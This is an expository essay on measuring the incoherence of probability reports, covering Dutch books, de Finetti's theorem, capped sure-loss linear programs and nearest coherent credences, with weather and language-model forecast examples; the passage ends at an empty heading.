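# Measuring probabilistic incoherence and finding the nearest coherent credences

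## What makes a set of probabilities incoherent?

A set of probability judgments is incoherent when no single assignment of probabilities could have produced all of them. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and the chance of no rain also at 60 percent is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100 percent. We can detect this conflict before knowing whether it rains. Philosophers have long treated such conflicts as a question about rational belief, but they also occur in practice. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, mention experts whose separate forecasts disagree, market makers whose inconsistent quotes let traders make a risk-free profit, and large language models, whose answers can shift with small changes in the prompt.

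A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Nobody can observe a credence directly, in a person or in a language model. Investigators can only observe a report, which is the probability that the person or model gives for one event. A report may not express a credence, and with language models it is far from obvious that it does. The mathematics below applies to reports in either case.

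Coherence is a property of a collection of probabilities, because a single report of 0.9 for rain has nothing to conflict with. Probabilities can conflict only when they are assigned to an event set, which is a list of events together with the logical relations among them. The atoms of an event set are the finest outcomes its events distinguish, and exactly one of them will happen. For example, the events "it rains tomorrow", "it is windy tomorrow" and "it is both rainy and windy tomorrow" have four atoms: rain with wind, rain without wind, wind without rain, and neither. The third event adds no atom because the first two determine whether it happens. Ten logically unrelated events would have 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, atoms. Logical relations reduce that number. Hess and Levine give the example of "rock", "paper" and "scissors or rock", which have only three atoms.

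### The axioms and the rules that follow from them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual three axioms of probability. No probability is negative. A proposition that must be true has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

For a finite event set, probabilities are coherent exactly when we can give every atom a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that each event's probability is the total weight of the atoms in which it happens. These weights form a probability distribution over the atoms, written π from here on.

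- Negation. A statement X and its negation split the atoms between them, so their probabilities sum to 1.
- Monotonicity. If X implies Y, every atom in which X happens is also one in which Y happens. Y collects all the weight of X and perhaps some more, so X is no more probable than Y.
- Conjunction. "X and Y" implies X and also implies Y, so by monotonicity it is no more probable than either. It has a lower limit too. The probability of "X or Y" is P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y), where the subtraction removes the weight that the sum counts twice. That probability cannot exceed 1, so P(X and Y) is at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1.
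- Total probability. X happens either with Y or without it, so P(X) = P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y). The same rule has a conditional form. The probability of X given Y, or P(X | Y), is P(X and Y) divided by P(Y), provided that P(Y) is not zero. Hence P(X) = P(X | Y)P(Y) + P(X | not Y)P(not Y), when neither Y nor its negation has probability zero.

Some of these rules are equations and others only set limits. Hess and Levine trace the equations to event sets that contain more events than they need, so that some of the probabilities determine others. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" determine the probability of "rainy". The limits come from the requirement that every probability lie between 0 and 1, including the probabilities of events that nobody asked about.

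Whether a set of probabilities is incoherent depends on which relations the event set includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes stricter and looser versions of the second axiom. The loosest requires certainty only about truths of propositional logic, and the strictest requires it about all necessary truths, such as that nothing is red and green all over. A reporter can have good reason to be unsure about a logical truth she has not worked out, but she is still incoherent under a strict version of the axioms. This problem arises for event sets whose logical relations are hard to see, and hardly arises in the rain and wind example.

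### Rain, wind and both

Suppose a language model outputs probabilities of 0.9 for rain, 0.2 for wind and 0.4 for both together. The table has a row for each event and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 otherwise.

| Event | Rain and wind | Rain only | Wind only | Neither | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
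| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The block of ones and zeros, three rows by four columns, is the incidence matrix M, and p is the column of reports. Multiplying M by the weights π gives, for each event, the total weight of the atoms in which it happens. The reports are coherent if some distribution π (non-negative weights that sum to 1) reproduces them exactly, so that Mπ = p.

No such weights exist here. The last row has a single 1, so the atom "rain and wind" must have weight 0.4. The first row then gives "rain only" a weight of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The second row gives "wind only" a weight of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, but a weight cannot be negative. "Neither" would get 0.3 to bring the total to 1, and the equations have no other solution.

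The model has assigned "rain and wind" a higher probability than "wind", which breaks the conjunction rule. The other pairs of reports are coherent: rain at 0.9 is compatible with wind at 0.2, and also with "rain and wind" at 0.4. The incoherence does not show that either of the two clashing reports in particular is mistaken. Lowering "rain and wind" to 0.2, raising "wind" to 0.4, or moving each to 0.3 would restore coherence. The axioms give no reason to choose one of these repairs over another.

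Hess and Levine work through the same matrix with "warm" in place of "wind", and draw the result. Each column of M is a list of the truth values that the three events take in one atom, so it is also the set of reports that someone who knew the outcome would give. Coherent reports are the weighted averages of these columns. If the three reports are the coordinates of a point in a cube, the four columns are four of its corners, and the coherent set is the tetrahedron between them. Its four flat faces correspond to four inequalities:

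- P(both) ≥ 0
- P(rain) ≥ P(both)
- P(wind) ≥ P(both)
- 1 + P(both) ≥ P(rain) + P(wind)

Each inequality requires one atom to have a non-negative weight. The model's reports violate only the third, where the atom's weight is the −0.2 calculated above.

### De Finetti's theorem

Coherence can also be characterised in terms of bets, rather than distributions over atoms, by treating each report as a price. A report of 0.4 for an event means that the reporter will buy or sell, for 40 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a combination of such bets that loses the reporter money in every possible outcome.

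The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A and B cannot both be true, and an agent has credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B". She will buy the tickets on A and on B for a total of 60 pence, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for 50 pence. The two tickets she buys together pay exactly what the one she sells pays, so she loses 10 pence whatever happens.

According to a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them. The theorem comes from his *Foresight* (1937), reprinted in English as de Finetti (1992), and the terms "coherent" and "incoherent" are also his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits proofs that coherent prices are safe from Dutch books to Lehman and Kemeny, who published independently in 1955.

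If some distribution π reproduces all the prices, then every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero over the atoms, weighted by π. Any combination of the bets also has an average gain of zero, so its gain cannot be negative in every atom.

For the other half, Hess and Levine use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. Here it implies that if no non-negative weights solve the equations, some package of bets never costs its holder anything at settlement and yet has a negative price, meaning the holder is paid to accept it. Geometrically, incoherent reports lie on the wrong side of at least one face of the coherent set, and the inequality for that face determines the bets. In the weather example, the violated inequality is P(wind) ≥ P(both), so the bettor buys the ticket on wind, sells the ticket on both, and comes out ahead in all four atoms.

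*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses that the theorem holds in both directions, which matters for testing language models. A few spot checks, on negations or conjunctions for example, can miss a violation that involves five events at once. But if no Dutch book can be made against a model's reported probabilities on an event set, the model has passed every check that the axioms allow on those reports. An investigator who builds the events out of atoms already knows their logical relations, so the test requires only the model's answers, not knowledge of what actually happened. Andrews adds that the model should stay in one role (a weather forecaster, for instance) throughout a batch of questions, because it is unclear why probabilities given in different roles should agree. The measurements that Andrews cites show systematic incoherence across several families of models.

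Whether incoherence is irrational is a separate question. Many authors have argued that it is, because nobody should be open to a sure loss. But an incoherent agent loses only if she bets, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she can decline. A bookie could also reverse every bet and hand her a sure gain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls the identification of credences with betting prices indefensible. An extra pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so sensible people do not value bets at their average payout. Some bets also change the belief they are meant to measure. For example, a person who is nearly sure that she will buy no bets today would be foolish to pay 90 pence for a ticket on that proposition. These are serious objections to a theory of belief, but the theorem is still an exact test of whether a set of numbers is coherent, because it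 relates prices to payouts and assumes nothing about what anyone believes or wants.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherent reports can be badly wrong. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) separate two standards for judgment, coherence (agreement with the axioms or with logic) and correspondence (agreement with the truth). Suppose one forecaster reports 0.05 for rain and 0.95 for no rain, and another reports 0.9 and 0.2. Whatever the weather, the first forecaster's reports are coherent because they sum to 1, and the second's are incoherent because they sum to 1.1. If it rains, though, each of the second forecaster's reports is far closer to the truth.

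Calibration is different again, because it concerns a long run of forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events to which she assigns a probability of 30 percent occur. A forecaster can easily be coherent without being well calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, she can report 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain every morning without contradicting herself.

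Conversely, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. Suppose that half the mornings in that town are clear and never bring rain, while the cloudy half bring rain 60 percent of the time, which gives 30 percent overall. A forecaster reports 0.3 for rain every morning. For "no rain" she reports 1 on clear mornings and 0.4 on cloudy ones. All three numbers match the long-run frequencies, so she is perfectly calibrated. But she is incoherent every day, because her two reports should sum to 1 and instead sum to 1.3 on clear mornings and 0.7 on cloudy ones.

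Dawid proves that a coherent Bayesian, someone who revises her probabilities by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, expects to be well calibrated. But that expectation is based on her own probabilities, which may be poor. Researchers disagree about whether coherence goes along with accuracy in practice. According to *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022), Bayesian approaches assume that obeying the axioms of probability makes judgments more accurate, while under other influential theories, accurate judgments need not be coherent.

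### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

A model that reports 0.7 for a statement and 0.31 for its negation is incoherent, because the two sum to 1.01 instead of 1. A model that reports 0.9 for each is also incoherent, with a sum of 1.8. Neither the definition of incoherence nor de Finetti's theorem as stated distinguishes these cases, since a Dutch book exists against both. The first discrepancy could be due to rounding, but the second makes it unclear whether the model rates the statement as more likely than its negation. Rounding alone can cause incoherence, as when a forecaster who thinks three candidates are equally likely to win gives each 0.33, for a total of 0.99.

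How easily a set of probabilities can be incoherent also depends on the event set. Three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 for rain, wind and both have a one in six chance of being coherent, because the tetrahedron of coherent points fills a sixth of the cube. For a statement and its negation, the coherent points form only a line across a square, so numbers picked at random will practically never be coherent. The same is true of any event set whose rules include an equation. If we could only classify probabilities as coherent or incoherent, nearly every person and language model would be classified as incoherent, and no one could tell whether a new model was an improvement on the last.

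A measure of incoherence should equal zero when the reports are coherent and be positive otherwise. Hess and Levine derive one from the distance between the reports and the coherent set. Andrews uses the profit that a bettor can guarantee herself when her stakes are limited.

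## How much could a bettor be certain to win against incoherent probabilities?

When reports serve as betting prices, as in de Finetti's theorem, a bettor can make bets of any size with the reporter, who loses whatever the bettor gains. A bet with stake b on an event E costs b·p(E) and pays b if E happens, so the buyer gains b(1 − p(E)) if it does and loses b·p(E) if it does not. If the stake is negative, the bettor sells the bet, so she collects the price at the start and pays out if E happens.

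In the weather example, with reports of 0.9 for rain, 0.2 for wind and 0.4 for both, the bettor wins by buying a bet on wind and selling a bet on rain and wind together. At stakes of £1, she pays 20 pence for the first and collects 40 pence for the second, so she starts 20 pence ahead. If it is rainy and windy, she collects £1 on the first bet and pays £1 on the second. If it is windy and dry, she collects £1 and owes nothing. If there is no wind, neither bet pays out. She makes at least 20 pence in every case.

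That figure depends on the size of the stakes as well as on the reports. If the bettor doubles both stakes, she is sure of 40 pence, and with stakes of £1,000 she is sure of £200, against the same three numbers. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, point out that the size of the stakes reflects how much the bettor wants to bet, not how incoherent the prices are. The sure loss is a useful measure only if we cap the stakes, because without a limit, reports that are off by a rounding error would have the same unlimited sure loss as wildly inconsistent ones.

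### Finding the best Dutch book

The bettor chooses a stake, which can be zero, for every event in the event set. These stakes give her a profit or loss in each atom, and the amount she can be certain of winning is her profit in the worst atom. She therefore looks for the stakes that maximize this profit. Andrews writes the sure loss as this maximum, with the absolute values of the stakes adding up to at most 1.

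This is a linear program, a problem in which we maximise a weighted sum of variables subject to limits that are also weighted sums. A minimum is not a weighted sum, but we can replace it with an extra variable t, the guaranteed profit, and require that t be no greater than the profit in any atom. Maximising t then pushes it up to the profit in the worst atom. If r, w and c are the stakes on rain, wind and both, the weather example gives four limits:

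- Rain and wind: t ≤ 0.1r + 0.8w + 0.6c
- Rain only: t ≤ 0.1r − 0.2w − 0.4c
- Wind only: t ≤ −0.9r + 0.8w − 0.4c
- Neither: t ≤ −0.9r − 0.2w − 0.4c

The cap adds a fifth, |r| + |w| + |c| ≤ 1. (Absolute values are not weighted sums either, so a solver splits each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold, neither of them negative.)

The best t is never below zero, because the bettor can always stake nothing. By de Finetti's theorem, it is zero when the reports are coherent. Computing time grows polynomially with the number of events and atoms, but the number of atoms can double with each new event. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, cite methods that add atoms to the calculation only as needed and have handled sets of thousands of probabilities.

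### Two ways to cap the stakes

Andrews's cap limits the total size of all stakes to 1. Another cap limits each stake separately to 1, however many bets there are. In the weather example, the best bets under the two caps differ only in size. The bettor puts 0.5 on wind and −0.5 on both under the first cap, and 1 and −1 under the second.

| Atom | Profit, total stakes at most 1 | Profit, each stake at most 1 |
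|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rain only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wind only | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The sure loss is 0.1 under the first cap and 0.2 under the second.

No other stakes can guarantee a higher profit. A coherent set close to the reports assigns 0.9 to rain, 0.3 to wind and 0.3 to both, and some distribution over the atoms gives these probabilities. Under that distribution, the bet on rain adds nothing to the bettor's average profit, since its price matches its probability. Each unit staked on wind adds 0.1, and each unit staked on both adds −0.1, so the average profit is 0.1(w − c). A guaranteed profit cannot be higher than the average. Since w − c is at most 1 under the first cap and 2 under the second, the guaranteed profit is at most 0.1 under the first and 0.2 under the second. This argument works because each capped sure loss equals a distance from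 the reports to the nearest coherent set, which De Bona and Finger prove for both caps.

De Bona and Finger adapted the second cap from a proposal by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. They prove that, with only these stakes, no Dutch book can be made against some incoherent reports. For example, suppose exactly one of four horses will win a race, and the reports are 0.5 for "horse 1 or 2 wins", 0.5 for "horse 1 or 3 wins", 0.5 for "horse 1 or 4 wins", and 0.76 for "horse 1 loses". The bettor sells the first three bets with a stake of 0.5 each and the last with a stake of 1. She collects 0.25 three times and 0.76 once, or 1.51 in total. If horse 1 wins, she pays 0.5 three times, and if any other horse wins, she pays 0.5 once and 1 once. Either way she pays 1.5 and keeps 0.01. This book requires the last stake to be twice each of the others, so with stakes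 of only −1, 0 or 1 she cannot guarantee a profit. De Bona and Finger solve the problem by allowing every value between −1 and 1.

### Scaling by what each side could lose

The size of a bet can be measured by its stake or by how much one side could lose. The bettor who buys the bet on wind for 20 pence can lose 20 pence, while the reporter who sells it to her can lose 80. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats each bet as an investment by both sides and divides the sure loss by the amount that one side has invested. That amount, called the side's escrow, is the deposit that would cover the most it could lose.

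On the two weather bets, each with a stake of £1, the bettor could lose 20 pence on the "wind" bet and 60 pence on the "both" bet, or 80 pence in total. The reporter could lose 80 pence and 40 pence, or £1.20 in total. The bettor's certain profit of 20 pence is 25 percent of her own escrow, about 17 percent of the reporter's, and 10 percent of the £2 staked. The £2 equals the sum of the two escrows because the two sides of each bet together put up its full stake.

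In the 2002 paper, Schervish and colleagues combine these three ways of sizing a single bet (called the bookie's escrow, the gambler's escrow and the neutral normalisation) with two ways of sizing a package of bets, either adding up the sizes of the individual bets or taking the largest. They derive these two rules from conditions that any such rule should meet. For example, doubling every bet should double the size of the package, a larger bet should never make the package smaller, and the package should never be larger than the sum of its parts. Among the rules that meet these conditions, addition gives the largest size and so the lowest rate of incoherence, and taking the maximum gives the highest rate. They size each bet separately first because a bettor who offsets gains on one bet against losses on another is already measuring incoherence.

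The table gives the highest rate that a bettor can guarantee against the three weather reports under each of the six combinations.

| Size of a single bet | Add the bets up | Take the largest bet |
|---|---|---|
| Most the reporter could lose | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Most the bettor could lose | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Stake | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The bottom row repeats the two stake caps, because dividing by the total stake is equivalent to capping the total at 1, and dividing by the largest stake is equivalent to capping each stake at 1.

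Scaling by the reporter's possible loss gives the share of her money at risk that she is certain to lose, the natural figure for someone worried about her own exposure. Scaling by the bettor's possible loss gives a rate of return, which a trader with limited capital would want to know about an arbitrage opportunity. Schervish and colleagues have found no comparable practical meaning for scaling by the stake, but that scaling has better mathematical properties.

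The difference is clearest for an event that cannot happen. Suppose someone reports 0.01 for it. The bettor sells her a £1 bet for a penny and never has to pay out. The reporter loses the whole penny she had at risk, so her rate of loss is 1. A report of 0.5 would also give a rate of 1, because she would lose all of her 50 pence, but a report of 0 would give a rate of 0. The bettor's rate of return has no upper limit, because the bettor risks nothing. Scaling by the stake gives 0.01 for the first report and 0.5 for the second, which matches the intuition that the second is much worse. Scaling by the stake also guarantees that if one reporter loses more than another whatever happens, on the same winning package of bets, her rate for that package is higher. The escrow measures guarantee this only when no single bet is a sure win for the side whose escrow is used.

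The best Dutch book may leave out some of the reports, even when they contribute to the incoherence. In Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, a reporter gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bettor who sells all three bets collects £1.50 and pays £1, for a profit of 50 pence on an escrow of £1.50, or one third. If she leaves out the third bet, her guaranteed profit falls to 30 pence, but her escrow falls to 70 pence, so the rate rises to three sevenths. The third bet would add only 20 pence of profit for 80 pence of escrow. Against reports of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which also total 1.5, her best rate is one third.

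Schervish and colleagues also apply their measures to people who never quote a betting price. In one example, a statistician has to decide whether an unknown mean is 0 or 1, and either mistake is equally bad. She follows the common practice of keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting 0 at 5 percent, however precise her measurements are. She assigns no probability to either hypothesis, but her choice of test implies a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. When the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, that trade-off makes sense only if the probability that the mean is 0 was 0.76 before she saw the data. When the standard deviation is 2, the probability has to be 0.67. The precision of her measurements doesn't affect whether the mean is 0, so her preferences in the two cases conflict. A bettor can exploit the conflict to take up to 8.3 percent of what she has at risk.

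### Objections to the betting interpretation

An incoherent reporter who refuses to bet loses nothing. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Jackson and Pargetter, is to imagine that she cannot refuse. She has to post prices, and an opponent then decides which side of each bet to take and how much to stake. If the opponent wants to make money, it would be foolish to post incoherent prices. But this shows only that coherent prices are prudent in a game most people never play, and even someone playing it might do best to post prices that differ from her credences.

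A Dutch book requires a person to accept a whole package of bets, and they can also sensibly refuse the package when they would accept each bet separately. The encyclopedia describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He would happily risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not four dollars on both, because he might have to walk home. People may also refuse bets because of their size. Large bets frighten people, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in whose work the Dutch book argument originated, noticed that they also can't be bothered with very small ones. The cap in the linear program doesn't address this, because it only fixes a unit, and the answer is the same whether that unit is a penny or a pound.

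The offer of a bet can change a person's credence even when the bet isn't about her own betting. Someone asked to risk £1,000 on the weather may think harder than someone asked for a casual estimate, or may suspect that the bettor has seen a better forecast. She would then revise her prices, and a set of bets based on the old ones might no longer guarantee a profit. This is much less of a problem for measuring incoherence than for collecting the money. In Andrews's procedure, the investigator asks the language model for probabilities without offering a bet and works out the stakes afterwards, so the stakes cannot have influenced the reports. The result applies to reports given with no money at stake, and the same model might output different numbers if the prompt described a wager.

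The objection philosophers have pressed hardest is that losing money is a practical fault, whereas incoherence is supposed to be a fault in what someone believes. The more reasonable of two reports can have the larger sure loss. Suppose a reporter has to price a bet that pays £1 if a mathematical claim is true. She knows the claim is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which, so a report of 0.5 reflects her evidence well. Yet if the claim is provable, a bettor who knows this can pay 50 pence for a bet that is certain to return £1. Had she guessed blindly and reported 1, she would have faced no sure loss. It is also doubtful whether credences that are harder to exploit are always better guides to action.

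### The Dutch book as evidence of inconsistency

Many defenders of the argument reply that the bets only display a conflict that exists whether or not anyone trades. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on exactly how the options were offered. In the weather example, the bet on wind pays whenever the bet on both pays, and also when it is windy and dry. A buyer who swapped the bet on both for the bet on wind could gain but never lose, yet the model's reported probabilities make the bet on wind half the price. These prices conflict whether or not anyone would accept them, and the 20 pence measures by how much.

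On this reading it no longer matters that the reporter can refuse to bet, or that a bettor might take the wrong side and lose. The objection about the bus fare still has some force. Christensen, a philosopher who defends the reply, says that credences "sanction" bets as fair even for someone who would never place them. But credences may sanction each of two bets without sanctioning the pair. He therefore restricted his later argument to imaginary agents who care only about money and value every pound equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault may then lie in the combination of beliefs and preferences, in which case we cannot blame the beliefs alone or extend the verdict to agents with other preferences.

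Not every violation involves two valuations of the same thing, either. A person who is 90 percent confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, because she has not heard that it was proved, violates the stricter versions of the axioms with a single credence. The argument may also assume part of its conclusion. We judge whether a bet on a proposition is fair by weighting the gain by the credence in the proposition and the loss by one minus that credence. Hedden has pointed out that this assumes credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

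In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) makes the comparison with logical inconsistency more exact. Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is false but consistent, because the words could have meant that all cats are mammals. Mahtani proposes that credences are incoherent if some set of bets the agent considers fair would lose her money under every interpretation. Her first example is a man with a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He would pay £1.10 for two bets that together return exactly £1, and he would lose the same 10 pence if "whales" meant fish or pencils.

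Mahtani's definition also excludes some sure losses that do not seem to reveal any incoherence. Suppose a woman's credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but she is only 80 percent sure that this is her credence. A bettor who could see all her credences would pay her 80 pence for a bet that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and be certain to gain 20 pence. Being unsure of one's own state of mind is hardly incoherent, and Mahtani's definition does not count it as incoherent, because the word "credence" could have meant something that made the sentence "her credence is 0.75" false.

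The linear program applies a similar test by requiring a profit in every atom, but the atoms depend on the relations the investigator has built into the event set. In the weather example, those relations hold by logical form, since "rain and wind" implies "wind" whatever the two words mean. If an investigator relies instead on the fact that Boston is in Massachusetts, a positive sure loss could mean that the reporter did not know that fact.

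Mathematical claims are a harder case because doubt about them can be sensible and still lead to a sure loss. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using rates of incoherence as a guide for this kind of uncertainty. They take up the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing.

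## How far are incoherent probabilities from the nearest coherent ones?

The sure loss measures how incoherent a set of reports is, but it does not give coherent probabilities to replace them. We can get both a measure and replacements by finding the coherent probabilities closest to the reports. Their distance from the reports measures the incoherence, and the probabilities themselves are the coherent approximation, or projection, of the reports.

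In the notation of the weather example, p is the list of reports, and every distribution π over the atoms produces a coherent list Mπ. The coherent approximation is the Mπ closest to p. The event set determines M and the reporter supplies p, so the investigator only has to choose how to measure distance.

### Four ways to measure the change

- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the coherent probabilities and the reports.
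- L2 or Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. It squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.
- L∞ distance is the largest single absolute difference.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up a term for each event. If the report is p and the coherent probability is x, the term is x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

We can measure someone's surprise at an outcome by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave it. If the true chance of an event is x, the KL term is how much more surprised, on average, a person who reported p will be than a person who reported x. Swapping x and p can change the value, so KL is called a divergence rather than a distance. Hess and Levine credit Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari with the proposal to use KL to correct incoherent probabilities.

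The weather reports were 0.9 for rain, 0.2 for wind and 0.4 for both. The table compares three repairs that leave rain at 0.9.

| Repair | L1 | L2 | L∞ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower "both" to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.092 |
| Raise "wind" to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.105 |
| Move each to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

The repairs are all the same distance away under L1. Under the other three measures, splitting the change gives a smaller distance, because one large change counts for more than two changes of half the size.

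### The nearest coherent weather reports

The report for both exceeds the report for wind by 0.2, and any repair has to close that gap.

Under L2, the nearest coherent point is (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), about 0.14 from the reports. It is where the perpendicular from the reports meets the face of the tetrahedron on which wind and both have equal probability.

Under L∞, the distance is at least 0.1, because at least one of the two conflicting reports has to move by 0.1 or more. It is exactly 0.1 only if the reports for wind and for both move to 0.3. Rain can then take any value from 0.8 to 1.0, because all these values are coherent with the other two and changing rain by up to 0.1 does not increase the largest difference. So most of the L∞ solutions change the report for rain even though it had no part in the conflict.

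Under L1, the nearest coherent probabilities keep rain at 0.9 and give wind and both the same value, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Every value in that range is equally close, because the rise in the probability of wind and the fall in the probability of both always add up to 0.2.

The KL projection is 0.9 for rain and about 0.29 for the other two. KL penalises a given change more heavily when the report is close to 0 or 1, so the report of 0.2 moves less than the report of 0.4, and they meet slightly below their midpoint of 0.3.

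### When is there only one nearest set?

Under L2 or KL, only one coherent set can be nearest to the reports. If two were tied for nearest, the set halfway between them would also be coherent, because the average of two distributions is a distribution, and it would be strictly closer to the reports than either. Under L1 and L∞, the halfway set can be at the same distance as the other two, as in the weather example.

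Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent set is unique for every measure that adds up a penalty for each event, if the penalties are strictly convex, are zero only when the report stays the same, and meet a mild continuity condition. At least one coherent set must also have a finite total penalty. KL can fail this last requirement, because moving a report of exactly 0 or 1 by any amount has an infinite penalty. If a model outputs 1 for a statement and 1 for its negation, every coherent set is infinitely far away. If it outputs 1 and 0.6, the only coherent set with a finite divergence assigns 1 to the statement and 0 to the negation, so the 0.6 has no effect on the result. Anyone using KL therefore has to decide in advance what to do with reports of exactly 0 or 1, which may only be the result of rounding.

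A range of nearest sets also leaves other probabilities undetermined. In an example from De Bona and Staffel (2021), *Updating Incoherent Credences*, put in terms of the weather, the reports are 0.4 for "rain and wind", 0.4 for "wind without rain", 0.9 for wind and 0.1 for no wind. The first two add up to 0.8 but should add up to 0.9. The L1 distance to coherence is 0.1, and we can divide the missing 0.1 between the first two reports in any way. The probability of rain given wind can therefore be anything from 4/9 to 5/9. The unique L2 projection is 0.44, 0.44, 0.88 and 0.12, which makes that probability exactly one half.

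Even a unique projection may not determine the distribution over the atoms. If the only reports are 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for wind, they are already coherent, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The probability of both rain and wind could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Why the distance equals the sure loss

In the weather example, the L∞ distance of 0.1 equals the sure loss when total stakes are capped, and the L1 distance of 0.2 equals the sure loss when each stake is capped. The following proof shows that these distances and losses match for any set of reports. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses it for the cap on total stakes, and only the fourth step differs for the cap on each stake.

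1. Let b be the list of the bettor's stakes. If the atoms have weights π, her average profit is b·(Mπ − p), which means that we multiply each stake by the difference between the coherent probability and the report, and add up the results. An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is on the worst atom. Her guaranteed profit is therefore the minimum of b·(Mπ − p) over all distributions π.

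2. The bettor chooses the stakes that make this minimum as large as possible. The sure loss is thus the value of a game in which she chooses b, and an opponent who has seen b chooses π to keep her profit down.

3. By the minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same if the opponent moves first. The theorem requires that the profit change linearly with each player's choice while the other's stays fixed, and that each player choose from a closed, bounded and convex set. The game meets both requirements, because the stakes within either cap form such a set and so do the distributions. We can therefore let the opponent choose π first and the bettor respond.

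4. Once π is fixed, so is the list of differences d = Mπ − p. A bettor with a total stake of 1 does best to put all of it on the event with the largest difference, buying if the difference is positive and selling if it is negative. Her profit is the largest absolute difference, and spreading the stake over several events could only bring in an average of smaller amounts. If instead she can stake up to 1 on every event, she stakes the full 1 on each of them, and her profit is the sum of the absolute differences.

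5. The opponent, knowing how the bettor will respond, chooses the π that minimises her profit. The result is the smallest L∞ distance from the reports to a coherent set under the cap on total stakes, and the smallest L1 distance under the cap on each stake.

Mathematicians call L1 and L∞ dual norms because, as in the fourth step, capping the stakes by one measure makes the sure loss equal the distance by the other. L2 is its own dual, so if the squares of the stakes can add up to at most 1, the sure loss equals the L2 distance. In the weather example, the bettor would stake about 0.71 on wind and −0.71 on both, for a guaranteed gain of 0.14. No way of capping the stakes makes the sure loss equal the KL divergence, because doubling all the differences doubles the sure loss but not the divergence.

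De Bona and Finger, who work in probabilistic logic (the study of reasoning from statements that carry probabilities), instead use linear programming duality in their proof. Their proof also covers probabilities reported as intervals. They note that Nau mentioned similar results in 1981.

They extend the result to caps on what each side could lose. When the cap is on the reporter's total possible loss, the sure loss is the smallest fraction ε that allows the reports to be made coherent by raising each one by up to ε times its distance from 1 or lowering it by up to ε times its own value. In the weather example, the probability of wind can rise to 0.2 + 0.8ε and the probability of both can fall to 0.4 − 0.4ε. They meet at one third when ε is one sixth, the 17 percent rate found earlier. When the cap is on the bettor's possible loss, the two limits swap, so wind can rise to 0.2 + 0.2ε and both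 can fall to 0.4 − 0.6ε. They meet at 0.25 when ε is 0.25. Which coherent probabilities count as nearest therefore depends on how the bets are scaled.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. Raising each of the first two by about 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount restores coherence. The L∞ distance, the largest of these changes, is therefore about 0.0111, and the L1 distance, their sum, is 0.0334. A bettor who stakes one third on each event, buying the first two and selling the third, is certain to win about 0.0111, which equals the L∞ distance.

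### A statement and its negation

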